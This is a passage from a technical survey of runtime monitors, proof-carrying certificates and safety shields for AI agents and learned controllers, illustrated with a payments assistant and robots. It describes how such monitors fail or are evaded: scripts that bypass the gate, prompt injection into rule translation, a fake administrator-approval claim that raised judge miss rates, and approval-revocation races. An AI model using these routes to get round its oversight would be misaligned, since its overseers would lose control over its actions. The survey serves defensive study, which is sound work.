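One of the three missed violations involved a script called `secure_archive.py`. The policy required the agent to check an archive's integrity before deleting the original file. The script wrote an archive, failed to encrypt it, and deleted the original straight away. VIGIL's record contained only the call that started the script, so the solver received no facts about the deletion. A payments assistant could cause the same problem with a script that makes ten transfers in one call, because an engine that checks only the call could not add up the transfers.

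A language model translates each skill's prose into VIGIL's policy language. In one case, it left out the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. The solver correctly found that moving a single appointment broke the translated rule, which produced a false alarm. Deterministic software rejects any translated rule that refers to things absent from the run, but it can't detect a missing qualifier. The translating model also receives samples of text from the run, some of which an attacker may have written, so prompt injection might influence the rule.

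When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts file names, options and other arguments from commands, VIGIL's recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% with the same solver. Much of VIGIL's accuracy evidently comes from recording these details carefully rather than from the logic.

### Actions that carry a proof

In the SMT design, the engine has to trust the solver, which is a large and complicated program. A second design requires each action to come with a certificate, a formal proof that the action meets the rule, which the small core of a proof assistant then checks. With the Lean theorem `cap_kept` from the previous section, the certificates for the two transfers would be:

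```
example : pay 430 60 ≤ 500 := cap_kept 430 60 (by decide)
example : pay 430 80 ≤ 500 := cap_kept 430 80 (by decide)
```

The instruction `by decide` makes Lean check whether the new total is within the cap. Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second, because 510 exceeds 500.

An engine that blocks only on a contradiction allows an action about which it has too few facts, while an engine that demands a certificate blocks it. The second kind also blocks a permitted action if nobody finds the proof. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gateway of this kind for financial agents and labels every action without an accepted proof "refuted". That label is too strong, because a failed attempt to prove that a trade is within its limits does not show that it exceeds them.

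The certificate also needs a trustworthy source for the number 430. If the model could supply this number, it could write 0 and prove that a transfer of 80 is allowed. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) deals with this problem for factual claims about tables of data, not for actions. In Ren's system, a proof can use a value from a table only if trusted software has looked it up and recorded it, and the model cannot create such a record. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model still has to translate each claim into Lean. One Claude model mistranslated 3.3% of 120 claims, and a stronger one mistranslated 1.7%.

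*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates for agents' actions in more detail. Each certificate contains the state before and after the action, a precondition, a postcondition, and proofs that both hold. A chain of certificates covers a whole run if each action starts from the state in which the previous one ended. The software checks the precondition, carries out the action, and then checks the postcondition. In a bank transfer, the money would already have been sent by the time the postcondition failed, so any condition meant to prevent the payment has to be in the precondition.

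Koomullil tested this on an agent that managed files in an isolated environment. The original plan was to provoke unsafe actions with prompt injection, but GPT-5 refused over 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. The Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of them, while a filter based on forbidden text patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that deleted or changed files.

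The gate blocked 12 of the 18 actions, or 67%, short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. All six actions that got through complied with the rules as written. Five were deletions, which a rule permitted up to a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other was a move of a recently modified file, which no precondition prohibited. The test is small, but it illustrates the limits of the guarantee. Lean had correctly checked the rules, but they didn't cover everything their author considered unsafe.

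### Proving the engine once

Another way to use Lean is to prove a theorem about the monitor in advance, rather than check a new proof for every action. Sankar and colleagues do this, and so do David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. The agent's actions then carry no certificates, and the monitor just runs its tests.

Their example is an agent that a security firm hires out to attack a client's website to find its weaknesses. The agent may send only two types of web request, only to the client's own addresses, and at most 10,000 in total. The monitor checks that each action has an authorised target, is of an allowed type, is not explicitly forbidden, stays within budget, and sends information only to approved places. The budget check works like the spending cap. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's server,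 the monitor blocks the next request.

Write $\text{Run}_C(P)$ for the actions that the monitor lets through when the agent proposes the sequence $P$ under the contract $C$. The central theorem is

$$\forall P:\; \text{Run}_C(P) \models C$$

In words, for any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, the actions that take effect satisfy the contract. The proof is by induction, like the earlier one for the day's total. Like that proof, it assumes nothing about the model, so the theorem holds even if an attacker controls the model.

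*VeriGuard* (2025) also does its proof in advance. It generates a policy function and a set of formal constraints from a request in ordinary language, then formally verifies that the function meets the constraints. The function then checks each action before the agent carries it out.

### What Lean leaves unproved about the deployed system

A Lean proof can be correct even if the running system doesn't match its definitions. David and colleagues list three conditions that whoever deploys the monitor must establish outside Lean. First, the monitor's description of each event must be correct. Second, every event must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and must not happen if the monitor refuses it. Third, the description must include every disclosure the contract is supposed to control.

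The second condition can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose an engineer places the monitor in the operating system's kernel, where it has access to all network traffic. Web traffic is normally encrypted by then, so the monitor can identify which server the agent is contacting but not which type of request it is sending. The monitor could not enforce the rule about request types, although the theorem would still be true. To enforce that rule, the monitor has to inspect requests before they are encrypted.

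Other projects that use Lean state similar limits. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, states that Lean certifies the formal statements but not that the model matches a deployed system. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which checks an agent's authority at the moment an action becomes final, lists cryptographic code and crash recovery among the things its Lean proofs do not cover. Crash recovery matters for the spending cap because the engine's computer could fail after the bank makes the transfer of 60 but before the engine records it. The engine could then restart with a total of 430 and allow the same transfer again.

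The Lean work is still useful for finding errors in the design. *PerMIT* reports corrections to its specification prompted by the formalisation. But a company that advertises a "Lean-verified" agent tells its customers very little unless it says which statement Lean checked and how that statement relates to the software in use.

### How long a check takes

Published times vary by a factor of almost a million, mainly because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.44 milliseconds for the solver alone. They compare this with 15.2 seconds for a language model acting as judge, which includes the time it takes to generate its whole answer.

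VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per recorded run. Building the typed facts took 0.06 seconds, running the solver took 0.27 seconds, and translating the rules with a language model took 4.05 seconds. A company could translate each skill's rules once and reuse them, which would leave about a third of a second. A live engine would have to repeat the solver step for every call it checks, so checking a long run would take longer in total. Even so, a delay of a third of a second is hardly noticeable for a payments assistant, though it would be far too slow for high-frequency trading.

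There is less evidence for certificates. Koomullil reports that Lean rechecks a finished certificate in under a second, but presents this as a rough guide rather than a benchmark. The figure excludes the time needed to find the proof. Rashie promises checks in microseconds, citing a figure of 5 microseconds from Amazon's tests of Cedar. Those tests timed a Lean program evaluating an access request, not Lean's core checking a new proof, and nobody measured Rashie's own gateway. David and colleagues give a bound instead of a time. They say the work per action does not grow with the length of the record if the monitor keeps running totals. That bound excludes the work of turning raw network traffic into events.

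## Which rules can be enforced at runtime, and which cannot?

The engines described so far can only allow or refuse a proposed action. Refusing actions is enough to enforce the spending cap, but not a rule such as "the assistant eventually pays every approved invoice", because refusing one action never makes another one happen. Ray works out exactly which rules such an engine can enforce.

### Sound and transparent gates

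Ray's gate decides on each action before it takes effect, using the history of actions that have already taken effect, and can't undo an action afterwards. The gate is *sound* if the actions it allows never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never interferes with an agent that is keeping to the rule. Soundness alone is too weak a requirement, because a gate that refuses every action is sound for any safety property that at least one trace satisfies.

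Ray's theorem states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for such a rule $P$ exactly when

$$P \text{ is a safety property} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Good}(P) \in \text{RA}$$

$\text{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken the rule, and $\text{RA}$ contains every set of histories that the gate can recognise with its memory. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a fixed number of states, a fixed number of slots for data such as a name, and counters, including one for each recipient and day. The theorem also assumes exact answers to questions such as "does this text contain personal data?".

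One direction of the proof works by constructing the gate. If the memory can recognise the good histories, the gate blocks every action that would turn a good history into a bad one and allows the rest.

Conversely, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace breaks the rule even though every finite opening of it could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of that trace one by one. At each step, a rule-abiding agent could have produced the same history and proposal, so a transparent gate must allow the action. It therefore allows the whole trace, which breaks the rule, so the gate isn't sound. Ray shows that the gate can't avoid this by making random choices or by replacing a bad action with a safe one, as monitors for physical controllers often do.

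Some rules require a control that keeps a record of earlier actions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that may select an unreviewed version of a program, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but only after the review. A plain list of permitted actions cannot enforce this rule, because it must either always allow directing traffic or always forbid it. In tests on 48 cases where the agent's plan went beyond its task, even a checker with the full history of actions let 11 through completely, because those violations depended on other data, such as which resources were involved or whether information was out of date. Zhu and Wang's full mechanism stopped all 48 and let all 48 matching harmless cases run to completion, though its policies had been written to cover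 these cases.

### Payments that need a confirmation

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Suppose the assistant proposes to pay a plumber. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation might never come, and the money will already be gone. If the gate refuses, it may have blocked an agent that would have sent the confirmation. More memory wouldn't help, because the gate has to allow or refuse the payment before there is any way to tell whether a confirmation will follow.

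A system that can hold actions back, which computer scientists call an *edit automaton*, doesn't have this problem. It keeps the payment in a buffer and releases it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never goes out and the rule still holds.

This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation doesn't depend on it. A bank can hold a transfer until the customer confirms it in an app. But if the confirmation is the plumber's receipt, and the plumber issues it only after being paid, the payment will never leave the buffer.

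Adding a deadline doesn't let the gate enforce the rule either. "A confirmation follows within a day" is a safety property, but the theorem applies to traces of actions that the gate can block, and the gate can't block the passing of time. The practical fix is usually to reverse the order. A gate can enforce "no payment before its confirmation", which is also a safety property, by recording which payments have a confirmation.

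### Running a rule and predicting its effects

Ray's undecidability result, described earlier for rules with two counters that can also go down, concerns only whether software can tell in advance if a rule could ever block anything. A gate can still enforce a rule for which nobody can answer this question, because it only has to update its counters and test the next action.

Software can answer this question for caps and revocations, whose counters only go up. Ray proves that the analysis needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the rule, although it may take exponential time. A change to the rule language could easily make the question undecidable by accident. If rules can compare one counter with another, "total paid minus total refunded" behaves like a counter that goes up and down, and two of those are enough for undecidability. A cap on net spending needs this kind of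 comparison, even though it looks like a small extension of the daily cap.

### Rules that depend on a classifier

The assistant's rule about personal data is a safety property, but the gate has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. The classifier can *miss* a violation or cause a *false block* by flagging a harmless email. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

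In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and those of violations follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. To miss only 5% of violations, the gate needs a threshold of about 0.86, and it then blocks about 20% of harmless actions. To miss only 1%, it needs a threshold of about 0.17, and it blocks about 43% of harmless actions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, these are the lowest false-block rates possible at those miss rates with the same scores, so improving on them requires better information, such as where an instruction came from.

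The chance of a miss also grows with the number of attempts. If each violation has an independent 1% chance of going undetected, an agent that attempts 20 has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through.

### What a conformal certificate promises

A company usually doesn't know the distribution of its classifier's scores, so *conformal* methods choose a threshold from examples. Suppose the company has 19 emails known to break the rule and sets the threshold at their lowest score. The gate misses a new violation only if that email scores below all 19. If the 20 emails are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however good or bad the classifier is.

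With 18 examples, even setting the threshold at the lowest score guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. This is above the 5% target, so the procedure blocks every email. Doing so satisfies the certificate, which limits misses but not false blocks. In general, $n$ examples can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ unless the gate blocks everything. A 1% target needs 99 known violations. If the target is 5% for a whole run of 20 actions, Ray's basic method divides it by 20, and the company needs 399. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division but requires a set of runs that resemble future ones.

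Ray tested this with 23 language models as judges, using 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might inject. Each calibration used half the data, so it had only 17 or 18 violations. That is too few for a 5% target, so all 23 gates blocked everything at that level, as they would have with any judge. At 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of ordinary requests. A newer judge would probably separate ordinary requests from injected goals better, and the test scored bare instructions rather than actual tool calls.

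The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples, and a company might draw a bad set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits this risk by guaranteeing, with a stated probability over the choice of calibration data, that the rate of missed attacks stays below a threshold. Its method searches for the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests while meeting that condition.

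A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate where errors matter most. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give the example of an agent paying an invoice when hidden text in an email redirects the money to a new account. In their data, about 12% of the fields in tool calls specified a target such as a recipient or an account. If every violation falls in those fields, a 1% limit across all fields permits violations in about $1/0.12 \approx 8\%$ of them. They therefore calibrate each type of field separately, but this leaves too few examples of the rare types. Their calibration sets had at most 22 fields containing credentials, far too few for a 1% limit.

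Exchangeability fails as soon as somebody attacks the classifier. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 violations and kept the threshold fixed. Miss rates rose clearly for 8 of the 11 judges tested, and for Gemma-2-9B they went from 23% to 80%. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ per action, a certificate of $\delta$ for a run of $H$ actions weakens to

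$$\delta + H\eta$$

Testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound on $\eta$, but this formula requires an upper bound. The spending cap and the revocation rule don't depend on how the text reads, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### Why old logs mislead

A company can't reliably predict a gate's effect by replaying last month's logs and counting what the gate would have blocked, because the logs don't record how the assistant would have responded to being blocked. Suppose the gate blocks an email containing the landlord's bank details. One assistant gives up, while another rewords the email and tries again. The two behave identically without a gate, so the company can't tell from its old logs which one it has. Ray proves that no method using only such logs and the judge's scores can determine in every case how much a safe gate would reduce the assistant's performance.

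To measure the effect directly, Ray ran a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. Ray did 949 runs with no gate and 949 with each of two gates, which used different judges and thresholds.

| Gate | Successful attacks, of 949 | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
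| 3B judge, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. It also cut completion of the office tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack on those tasks succeeded even without a gate. The drop from 45 to 30 attacks with the lighter gate could have been due to chance.

Ray then reran 389 matched pairs. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the strict gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes these five to a blocked call that led the agent to take a different path, on which the attack succeeded. Some of them may be noise, since runs without a gate had 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 on the same tasks in the rerun. The logical point doesn't depend on these five pairs, and it can help in designing gates. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, a gate that tracked what it had already blocked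 wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step. Both kept the risk of an unsafe run to 5%.

### When detectors fail together

Companies often use several detectors. Multiplying their error rates gives the rate at which they all fail together if the failures are independent, but the actual rate can be much higher if they are not. Suppose one detector fails in 100 of 10,000 cases (1%) and another in 200 (2%). If the failures are independent, both detectors fail in 2 cases (0.02%) and at least one fails in 298 (2.98%). If every failure of the better detector is also a failure of the other, both fail in 100 cases (1%). If the failures never coincide, at least one fails in 300 cases (3%).

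The difference matters most when one detector is supposed to back up the other. If both look for the same data and the gate blocks when either raises an alarm, a leak requires both to fail, and the true risk can be 50 times an estimate that assumes independence. The assumption hardly changes the estimate when one detector looks for names and the other for account numbers, because a single failure is then enough for a leak. Detectors with similar training data are likely to fail together. If an agent runs the same deterministic redaction tool twice on one file, the second run always misses whatever the first one missed.

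*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues) calculates the worst-case risk for a whole run. In its example, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent combines the result with a second file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and proposes sending both to a vendor. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the 10% and 20% add up to a 30% risk. If the three probabilities were independent, the risk would be 27.2%. A gate set to block at 30% would therefore wrongly allow the transfer if it assumed independence.

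An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only how often each fact and each pair of facts holds. Their bound can be too high but never too low. Computing it took an average of 0.22 seconds on 197 runs of shell commands and 0.30 seconds on 377 runs of tool-using agents. With a 20% risk limit, the method flagged every run of shell commands whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence flagged 60% of them. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't establish that it prevents leaks in practice, because the error rates were random numbers and the comparison used only small runs.

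On long runs the bound tends to rise towards 100%, because each merge of uncertain data makes the worst case worse. The bound also depends on measured error rates, and a detector that makes no mistakes in 300 tests could still have a failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the detectors fail. That is hard to accept for a language model that reads untrusted text, given Ray's experiment with the added approval claim.

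### Assumptions outside the theorems

These results, for both exact rules and classifiers, concern only actions that reach the gate. An agent that can also run scripts may be able to reach the bank without going through the gate. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) analyses 15 ways for an agent's actions to take effect, and finds that five avoid every control design except one in the operating system's kernel. Security engineers call the absence of such gaps *complete mediation*.

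The record has to be complete as well, as VIGIL's inferences from missing entries already showed. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, make this assumption explicit by giving it a term in their security theorem. Their system produces a signed record of each run, in which every entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. The record comes with a contract, which states what the agent may do and for how long, and a replay context containing the tool responses and other inputs that an auditor needs to repeat the run. The theorem bounds the chance that the auditor's software accepts a run that broke one of the guarantees:

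$$\Pr[\text{wrongly accepted}] \le \text{negl} + \varepsilon_{\text{tc}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The term $\text{negl}$ is the negligible chance of forging a signature or finding two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The other three terms are the chances that an action had an effect without being recorded ($\varepsilon_{\text{tc}}$, for trace completeness), that an undeclared input influenced a step ($\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$), and that the recorder's clock ran backwards ($\varepsilon_{\text{clock}}$). These three depend on how well a company runs its systems, so longer cryptographic keys don't reduce them. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate these chances. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gate or the recorder.

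They do show how to control $\varepsilon_{\text{tc}}$. Only one component holds the credentials needed to make changes, and it must get a signed receipt from the recorder before each change. For the payments assistant, a single program holds the key to the bank account and records each transfer before sending it. If the computer crashes after recording a transfer but before sending it, the recorded total is too high, so the engine might refuse a legitimate payment but won't let payments exceed the cap. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. As Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, a harmful run can still pass every check if the contract permits it.

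Permission can also end between the check and the action. For example, the user might revoke the assistant's access after the gate confirms it but before the bank executes the transfer. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* requires a complete and current justification at the instant the action becomes final. A second check just before that instant isn't enough. In tests with separate approval and ticket services, it caught every revocation made before it ran but none made afterward. The service that makes the change therefore has to check the permission in the same indivisible step.

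LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval, but it doesn't check the approval again when the tool runs. In 23 test runs where the facts changed after the model had made its request, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised changes, and the protected version refused all 28. The model had no turn between the facts changing and the tool running, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have stopped the action. The paper also collects 17 security advisories about agent products. In 5, an approval still counted after the facts had changed, such as when somebody rewrote a script after a user had approved running it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

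An indivisible step is harder to arrange when one company manages the approvals and another holds the money. The paper's solution is a single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the permit, and the bank uses it up as it makes the transfer. The permit remains valid until it expires, even if the user revokes access first. With a ten-second permit, the assistant's third rule can therefore guarantee only that it stops sending within about ten seconds of revocation, and the specification should state this. A shorter permit reduces this delay but can expire before a slow system uses it. In one test with sixteen processes running at once, 95.5% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and almost all finished within 300 milliseconds.

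## Can a machine be proved safe when its learned controller cannot?

A proof engine can enforce the spending cap just by refusing transfers, because the money then stays where it is. But refusing a command doesn't stop a car that is already travelling at 10 m/s. A monitor for a vehicle or robot therefore needs a safe action to replace the unsafe one, and it has to intervene while that action can still prevent an accident.

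The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. It was originally meant to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The high-performance controller can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it, because the proof covers the safe controller and the rule for switching to it.

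### When a robot may accelerate

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove that a whole family of robot controllers avoids collisions. In their simplest model, obstacles stand still and the control program runs at least once every $e$ seconds. A moving robot may always brake at full power $B$. It may accelerate at full power $A$ only if the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle satisfies

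$$d > \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A e^2}{2} + e v\right)$$

where $v$ is its speed. Take a speed of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed, which is 10 m. The second term covers the cycle that passes before the program can intervene again. An accelerating robot travels $Ae^2/2 + ev = 1.01$ m in that time. It also ends the cycle at 10.2 m/s, and the extra speed adds $A/B$ times 1.01 m, or about 0.40 m, to its stopping distance. The total is about 11.4 m.

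When the robot is 12 m from the obstacle, the monitor lets the learned controller accelerate. One cycle later the robot is 10.99 m away and needs 10.40 m to stop, which leaves 0.59 m to spare. But at its higher speed, it would have to be at least about 11.8 m away to accelerate again, so the monitor overrides the controller and brakes.

At 11 m, the monitor blocks acceleration and brakes at once, and the robot stops 1 m short of the obstacle. If it had accelerated for one more cycle, it would have hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s, even with full braking afterwards.

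The proof has the same structure as the one for the spending cap. The invariant is $d > v^2/(2B)$, which means the robot can still stop in time. Braking preserves it, as does accelerating if the test passes, so it holds after any number of cycles, whatever the learned controller proposes. Mitsch and colleagues checked this in KeYmaera, a proof assistant for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion. Because the proof uses symbols rather than particular numbers, it covers every choice of speed, brakes and cycle time. They also proved that a robot under these rules can still reach a goal, which rules out the trivial solution of never moving.

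### Deriving the monitor from the proof

In an ordinary Simplex design, engineers work out the switching rule separately for each system, and they can easily choose a bad one. A monitor that waits until $d = 0$ detects the collision too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that waiting for the invariant to fail is also too late, because the fallback is then no longer guaranteed to work. Their method derives the monitor's test from the verified model, along with a proof that the test is correct.

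The safety theorem about the model has the form

$$\text{start} \rightarrow [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\; d > 0$$

The star means any number of cycles, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". "Motion" stands for differential equations that describe how position and speed change. To build a monitor, ModelPlex starts from a related formula stating that *some* run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the new one. KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, reduces this formula to ordinary arithmetic before the machine is switched on, so the onboard computer only has to insert the measured values.

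ModelPlex produces three monitors. The *controller monitor* tests whether the verified model permits the proposed action. For the robot, this is the distance test above. The *model monitor* tests whether the motion in the last cycle was possible according to the model. The *prediction monitor* tests whether the proposed action would remain safe even if the motion departed from the model by a stated amount. If a test fails, the fallback takes over.

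These formulas assume exact real numbers, which processors can't handle efficiently. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore translate the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs and test the result on commercially available robots. They do not prove that the physical environment behaves as the model assumes.

### Wet roads and mistaken sensors

Platzer (2019) notes in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming a verified bouncing-ball model "car" does not make any real car safer. The model was also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumed that a ball loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball therefore violates the monitor derived from the model.

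Suppose a wet road reduces the robot's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The monitor triggers full braking at 11 m, as before, but the robot now needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. After the first cycle, the model monitor can detect that the speed has fallen by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can. A monitor designed for the weaker brakes would have allowed the robot to accelerate only if the obstacle was at least about 14.0 m away, instead of 11.4 m. But somebody has to supply the figure of 4 m/s² in advance. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit.

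Moving obstacles also require more space. If pedestrians may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s, the threshold rises to about 14.6 m, because a pedestrian can cover 3.2 m before the robot stops. The guarantee is also weaker, since it covers only whether the robot will be stationary in any collision. It can't rule out collisions altogether, because a pedestrian can always walk into a stationary robot.

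Measurement errors are manageable if they have a known limit. In Mitsch and colleagues' model, a position error of up to half a metre adds half a metre to the threshold. But many vehicles rely on a neural network to find obstacles in camera images, and the network might miss a pedestrian. Adding half a metre doesn't help if the monitor has no obstacle to measure the distance to. It would correctly calculate from the data it received that the road is clear, and let the car accelerate.

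This is probably the most serious gap for self-driving cars, because it puts a learned component back into the trusted base. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses it by applying the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime monitoring as a complement to testing and proof, especially while complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts "remains out of reach".

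### Fallbacks that don't always work

Braking is a good fallback for a slow warehouse robot but a worse one for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could satisfy the weaker guarantee by stopping where an approaching vehicle can't avoid it. They prove a stricter version in which the robot also leaves others enough room to brake, but this requires limits on their speed, reaction time and braking ability.

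A monitor can let the learned controller act freely only in states from which the fallback controller can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to extend that freedom by switching between several fallback controllers according to the situation. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

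Avoiding collisions may not be enough either, because a safe detour could leave a vehicle with too little of its budget to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the mission feasible.

### Learning behind a shield

A controller that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduces a *shield*, a program that prevents such actions during and after training. Software computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

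Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres poses no immediate danger, but three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

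The software finds this limit by treating the problem as a game with 602 states. The environment sets the flows, within the stated ranges, and the shield sets the valve. The shield allows an action if it can avoid a violation from then on, whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model of the environment. If the real inflow exceeds 2 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds.

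A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. If the shield replaces choices, the designer has to decide how to reward the learner when that happens. A learner that receives the reward for the replacement action has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop either, so the shield has to stay on after training whichever the designer chooses.

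Building a shield used to require expertise in formal modelling. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the formal model automatically for a set of simple grid worlds, so users can add a shield within an ordinary training script. A real vehicle doesn't come with a simulator that matches it exactly, so somebody would still have to build and justify its model.

### What caution costs

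Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used ModelPlex monitors while a simulated car learned to follow another car. The learner could accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. After training, they tested it from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would have led to a crash. In a second test, they disturbed the distance between the cars at random, with a 5% probability, which the verified model did not allow for. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

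| Setting | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees. But the monitored car fell behind and lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often with monitors, but their table shows that it did so more than five times as often. It kept a steady distance more often, in 3.7% of cases compared with 0.6% without monitors. Neither car had learned to drive well, so the experiment supports the safety claim but gives little evidence of how much performance a competent controller would lose.

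Fulton and Platzer also handle a mismatch between the model and reality differently from ModelPlex. When the model monitor's check fails, their learner may try any action, because the proof no longer shows that the "safe" actions are safe. As they raised the disturbance setting from 5% to 50%, crashes rose from 3 to 41. At the 50% setting, rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

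Some of the caution comes from simplifications in the model rather than real danger. In the simplest model, a moving robot can only accelerate or brake at full power. At 10 m/s and 11.2 m from an obstacle, it has to brake fully, although holding its speed would be safe at any distance over 11 m. Mitsch and colleagues also simplified the arithmetic by measuring distance along whichever of two axes gives the larger value. If the obstacle lies diagonally ahead, the robot needs up to 16.1 m instead of 11.4 m. Their later models remove both simplifications but need longer formulas and new proofs.

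### Checking the network against the same condition

In some cases the learned controller can itself be proved safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove in advance that the network always meets the condition ModelPlex would otherwise test at every cycle. For the robot, they would have to show that whenever $d > v^2/(2B)$, the network either brakes fully or proposes an acceleration that passes the test. The model's safety theorem then also applies to the network, for a journey of any length. Methods that simulate the network and the vehicle together usually guarantee safety for only seconds.

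Efficient tools for analysing networks accept only linear conditions, but the robot's condition contains $v^2$. Teuber and colleagues split it into linear approximations and used exact reasoning where these weren't good enough. On a standard benchmark for aircraft that avoid collisions by climbing or descending, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. In others the network was unsafe, and they identified every region of inputs where it gave bad advice. Engineers could retrain the network on those regions or use a fallback there.

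This removes the need to monitor the network's choices, but the proof still depends on the physical model. A wet road would invalidate the proof, just as it invalidates the monitor's calculation.

### Why an email has no brakes

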